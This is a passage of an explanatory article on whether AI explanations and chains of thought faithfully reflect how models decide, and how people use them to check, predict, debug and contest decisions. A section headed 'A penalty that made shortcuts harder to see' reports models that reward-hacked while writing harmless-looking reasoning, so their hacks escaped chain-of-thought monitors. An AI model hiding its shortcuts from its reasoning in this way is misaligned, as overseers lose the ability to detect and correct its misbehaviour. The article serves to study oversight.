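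The gains were also small when the second version was a related question written by another model, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions that rise came from more predictable answers, not better text. Training on cues didn't help with these related questions, and training on related questions didn't help with cues. The models therefore seem to have learned to report a certain family of influences rather than to explain their decisions in general. The models' accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by only one or two points.

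The shop could build training pairs from messages with and without their order numbers. This would probably teach the model to mention when an order number has changed a label. Given the failed transfer, it might not teach the model to mention the customer's postcode.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Rewards can also teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

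Google did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

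| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking probably increased, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Those left out of the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those openly mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A careful reader could still have spotted most of the hacks, but a count of suspicious words would have been badly misleading.

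In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible in this way, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the text, rather than training in general, caused the drop.

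## What people can do with the text

Text that leaves out the order number may still be good enough for some purposes. Suppose the clerk only wants to know whether "complaint" is the right label for the message about the third leaking kettle. The model's sentence mentions another faulty kettle and sarcasm. The clerk finds both in the message and accepts the label. This works even if the order number produced the label, because the clerk can tell from the message whether it is a complaint.

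The same sentence is a poor guide to how the model will label later messages. A clerk who believes it will expect the model to label a message from a happy customer with a similar order number "praise", and may be wrong.

| Use | What the person asks | What the text has to supply | Must it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | Is this label right? | Claims that the person can verify | No |
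| Predicting the model | What label would another message get? | The conditions on which the label depends | Yes |
| Finding faults | Why does the model get such messages wrong? | The actual cause of the error | Yes, unless someone tests it separately |
| Contesting a decision | Should this decision stand? | The rule and the facts behind it | Only if the objection is to how the model decided |

People easily confuse a reason for an answer with an account of how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine participants took its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it got its answers, especially if the responses came in steps or cited sources. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected that view.

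### Six layouts for the same reasoning

A person can check a text more easily if its layout makes errors easy to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats. GPT-5 generated all of them, for arithmetic word problems, questions that combine facts from several passages, and logic puzzles:

- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
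- one of five sampled chains of thought, with a score for how far the five agreed
- a plan, then its execution
- an ordered series of subproblems
- a general template from earlier solutions, filled in for this problem

Of 140 problems, the researchers kept the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 texts from nine of these problems. Fifty people recruited through announcements in university classes completed the study. Each looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, some with an error and some without. They also rated the formats on another problem and chose a favourite at the end.

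| Format | Favourite (%) | False alarms (%) | Planted errors located (%) | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Sampled chains | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Subproblems | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Template | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 | 3.54 | 3.08 |

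(A false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct text.)

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems although plain steps help them more. The evidence for this preference is weak. Plans got 13 votes and plain steps got 11, and on eight more specific questions, such as which format made the steps easiest to understand, people chose plain steps slightly more often than plans or subproblems. The mismatch is clearer on one of those questions, where 16 people said subproblems best supported critical evaluation and only 6 chose plain steps, yet subproblems produced the most false alarms.

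Plain steps were much better than plans for locating errors, but only slightly better than subproblems. The false-alarm rates are less certain because each is based on fewer than 50 judgments. The percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgments for plain steps and 5 in 24 for subproblems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A reader can correct a wrong sum by redoing it, but has no calculation to redo when a model labelling a customer's message writes "the customer is being sarcastic".

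Participants could often find a wrong step, but they disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was 0.30 for plain steps and ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Du and colleagues' models also had trouble picking out the steps that mattered. Readers can therefore check a text well without being able to tell which parts affected the answer.

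### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

The clerk also has to reject wrong labels, and a fluent explanation can make that harder. In an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Participants saw an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| Shown with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right (%) | People correct when the AI was wrong (%) |
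|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Both | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, although participants opened one only about a quarter of the time. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so fake or inaccurate links might not have helped.

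The best option depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, links alone gave the best overall result, at 52.6%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations alone would have given 72.1% and links alone 69.2%. A shop with a good classifier could therefore make fewer mistakes overall by showing its clerks explanations, even though they would catch fewer of the classifier's errors.

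Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. One wrong response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A reader can use such a contradiction without knowing how the model reached its answer, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations.

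Fact-checking shows a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether claims were true using ChatGPT's explanations. When the explanation was wrong, people judged only 35% of the claims correctly. On the same claims, people without help got 49% right, and people who saw retrieved evidence got 54%.

An AI system's answer can mislead people even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. To measure the added effect of an explanation, researchers therefore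 have to compare the answer with an explanation to the answer alone.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made that comparison using hard science and mathematics problems that participants were unlikely to solve. There were five groups of 25 people, and half of the answers were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

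| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought | 76.0 | 55 |
| Summary of that chain of thought | 64.6 | 52 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 47 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly when they saw either a chain of thought or two-sided arguments, compared with 53.8% when they saw only the answer. The chains of thought greatly increased acceptance of right answers and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, even though R1's text is the kind that Bhambri's participants found tiring to follow. Palod and colleagues call chains of thought persuasive but not informative, and say that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support so sharp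 a contrast.

The two-sided arguments were the only text that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, though a fall of six points on about 100 judgments per group is weak evidence. If the effect is real, unfaithful text can help people check answers. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how R1 had decided, but they gave people points to weigh against each other.

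The clerk may also know something that the model doesn't, such as what the customer said on the phone. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked an important piece of information. They still agreed with it 81.3% of the time when they saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a long one, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) found that summaries of a model's reasoning raised trust without improving people's performance, while full chains of thought from an open model lowered it.

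Some results are positive. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% on questions about whom or what to trust. Average accuracy can still rise when people make poor decisions in the cases where the explanation is wrong.

### Predicting the next decision

If an explanation gives the conditions on which a decision depends, a reader should be able to predict what the model will do when those conditions change. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. A person reads an input, the model's output and its explanation, then infers the output for a different input or says that the explanation isn't enough. The measure has two parts:

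- **Precision** is how well these inferences match what the model does.
- **Generality** is how wide a range of other inputs the explanation covers.

"Messages about repeated faults are complaints" is more general than "This kettle leaks" because it also covers messages about toasters. The first statement has low precision if the model labels many messages about repeated faults "praise".

Later studies also ask for predictions without the explanation, because a reader can often guess that a model will answer similar questions the same way. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. Participants predicted once after seeing the original question and answer, and again after reading GPT-4's explanation.

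Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The increase in confidence was far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy, though part of it may come from seeing the question a second time.

The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. They were less useful when the new question changed a condition they didn't cover. Some made predictions worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so a participant dropped a correct prediction and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

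Tests with models as the readers give better results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make two-way classifications, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

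    normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
                      / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had made the same decision, which suggests that the model's own explanation contained some information about the model itself.

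However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. It is also unclear how much the explanations would help people. Hong and Roth also tested model readers on their questions, and explanations raised the models' accuracy by about 15 to 30 points on average, compared with two points for people. On items that both judged, the model reader and the human made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

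Whether explanations help also depends on the kind of behaviour they explain. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Before training, the models' explanations did not help any of the five model readers. After training, the models gave confident, specific accounts of what would change their behaviour. These accounts helped weak readers, but they were often wrong and so misled strong readers. The shop's task is closer to Mayne's classifications, so its explanations might do better, but the shop would have to test them on its own messages.

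### Finding faults in the model

Mayne and colleagues also give an example of an explanation that points to the wrong cause. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve and kill the men. The stated principle can't explain both decisions, and only the genders had changed.

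A developer who believed the explanation would have looked for a fault in how the model treats action and inaction. The researchers found the inconsistency by testing the explanation. Unfaithful text can therefore help someone find a fault if it is specific enough to be proved wrong and they test it.

When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task, rather than conceal bias.

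The shop could use the same approach on a batch of wrong labels. As in the 2020 error analysis, a pattern in the text can suggest a cause to test. If the text mentions sarcasm for many of the wrongly labelled messages, the developer could rewrite some of them without the sarcasm and run them again. If the labels stay the same, collecting more sarcastic messages for training probably won't fix the problem.

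### A moderation model that works from written rules

Content moderation combines several of these uses. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download and use to classify content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model receives a written policy and the content, then writes a chain of thought and a decision. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, in its own products. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a newer model with a similar reasoning mode, intended partly for audits.

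Suppose the shop runs a customer forum with two rules:

    R1  Do not post private contact details of staff.
    R2  Criticism of staff is allowed, even if it is harsh.

Someone posts: "Dana at returns is useless. Tell her yourself: 555-0142." The model might output:

    violation:  yes
    rule:       R1
    rationale:  The post gives a staff member's private phone number.

Even if the rationale is not faithful, a moderator can check whether R1 covers phone numbers, whether the post contains one, and whether that number is private, which the model may have had no way of knowing.

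The moderator can't tell from reading the text alone whether the word "useless" influenced the decision, which R2 forbids. To check, the moderator could delete the phone number and run the post through the model again. If the model still reports a violation, it may be penalizing harsh criticism. Removing R1 from the policy would test whether the decision depends on the rule the model cited.

The short rationale is also different from the chain of thought. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends telling the model to decide and then justify its decision briefly, with rule numbers:

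    policy + post → chain of thought → decision → rationale

The model writes the rationale after it makes the decision, so the rationale can't affect the decision. A moderator who wants to see text that could have affected the decision needs the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' chain of thought can contain hallucinations, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI did not train the chain of thought directly. This avoids penalties that can teach a model to hide its shortcuts, but it doesn't make the text accurate.

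People also need to check the decisions. In a strict test that required applying several policies at once and getting every label right, the larger model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the larger model.

OpenAI's guide says the model can reduce the mental load on moderators, but cites no experiment to support this. The technical report tests the model's labels, not whether moderators make better decisions with its reasoning.

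The closest evidence comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third had a general description of the rule, and a third had labelled words. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

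The general descriptions made no difference to speed, and most moderators looked at them only when in doubt. The labelled words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on posts where the researchers had deliberately supplied a wrong one. These moderators knew the policy well, which may have kept the wrong explanations from misleading them. The labels were based on human annotations because the best available model was too unreliable at producing them.

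The experiment therefore shows that good labels can save professionals time, but not that text from a model improves their decisions. Such text may be risky for less experienced readers. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), 2,400 people rated GPT-3's explanations as fluent and persuasive, and the study found that this persuasiveness could lead people to misjudge whether a post was hateful. The shop could ask its model to quote the words that break each rule, which would make its output more like the format that helped at Snapchat.

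### Contesting a decision

The person who wrote about Dana may want to appeal. The stated reason, "The post gives a staff member's private phone number", is specific enough to dispute, and the person could reply that 555-0142 is the returns desk's public number. If that is true, the post doesn't break R1, and the forum should restore it regardless of how the model reached its decision. If the notice said only that the post "violates our guidelines", the person wouldn't know what to dispute.

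Other objections concern the decision process itself. A user might suspect that the model is harsher on posts in a particular dialect, or that it removes slurs that a group has reclaimed even when the policy allows them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) calls it an open question whether moderation models follow their own policies on such language. A single rationale can't settle this, because an unfair decision can come with a reason that would be valid in another case. Someone would have to compare decisions on similar posts, or reword a post and run it again, which the forum can do much more easily than the user.

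Records help with both kinds of appeal. OpenAI's guide describes how Osprey, an open-source moderation tool, can log the policy category and the model's rationale for each decision. A reviewer can check the facts in the rationale against the post and see whether similar posts received the same treatment.

But refuting the stated reason may not change the model's decision. If the reviewer adds to the input that the number is public, the model might still report a violation and cite another rule. In a bottleneck, correcting the text would change the classifier's entire input. Here the model still receives the original post, so the reviewer should decide the appeal from the rules and the facts instead of running the model again.
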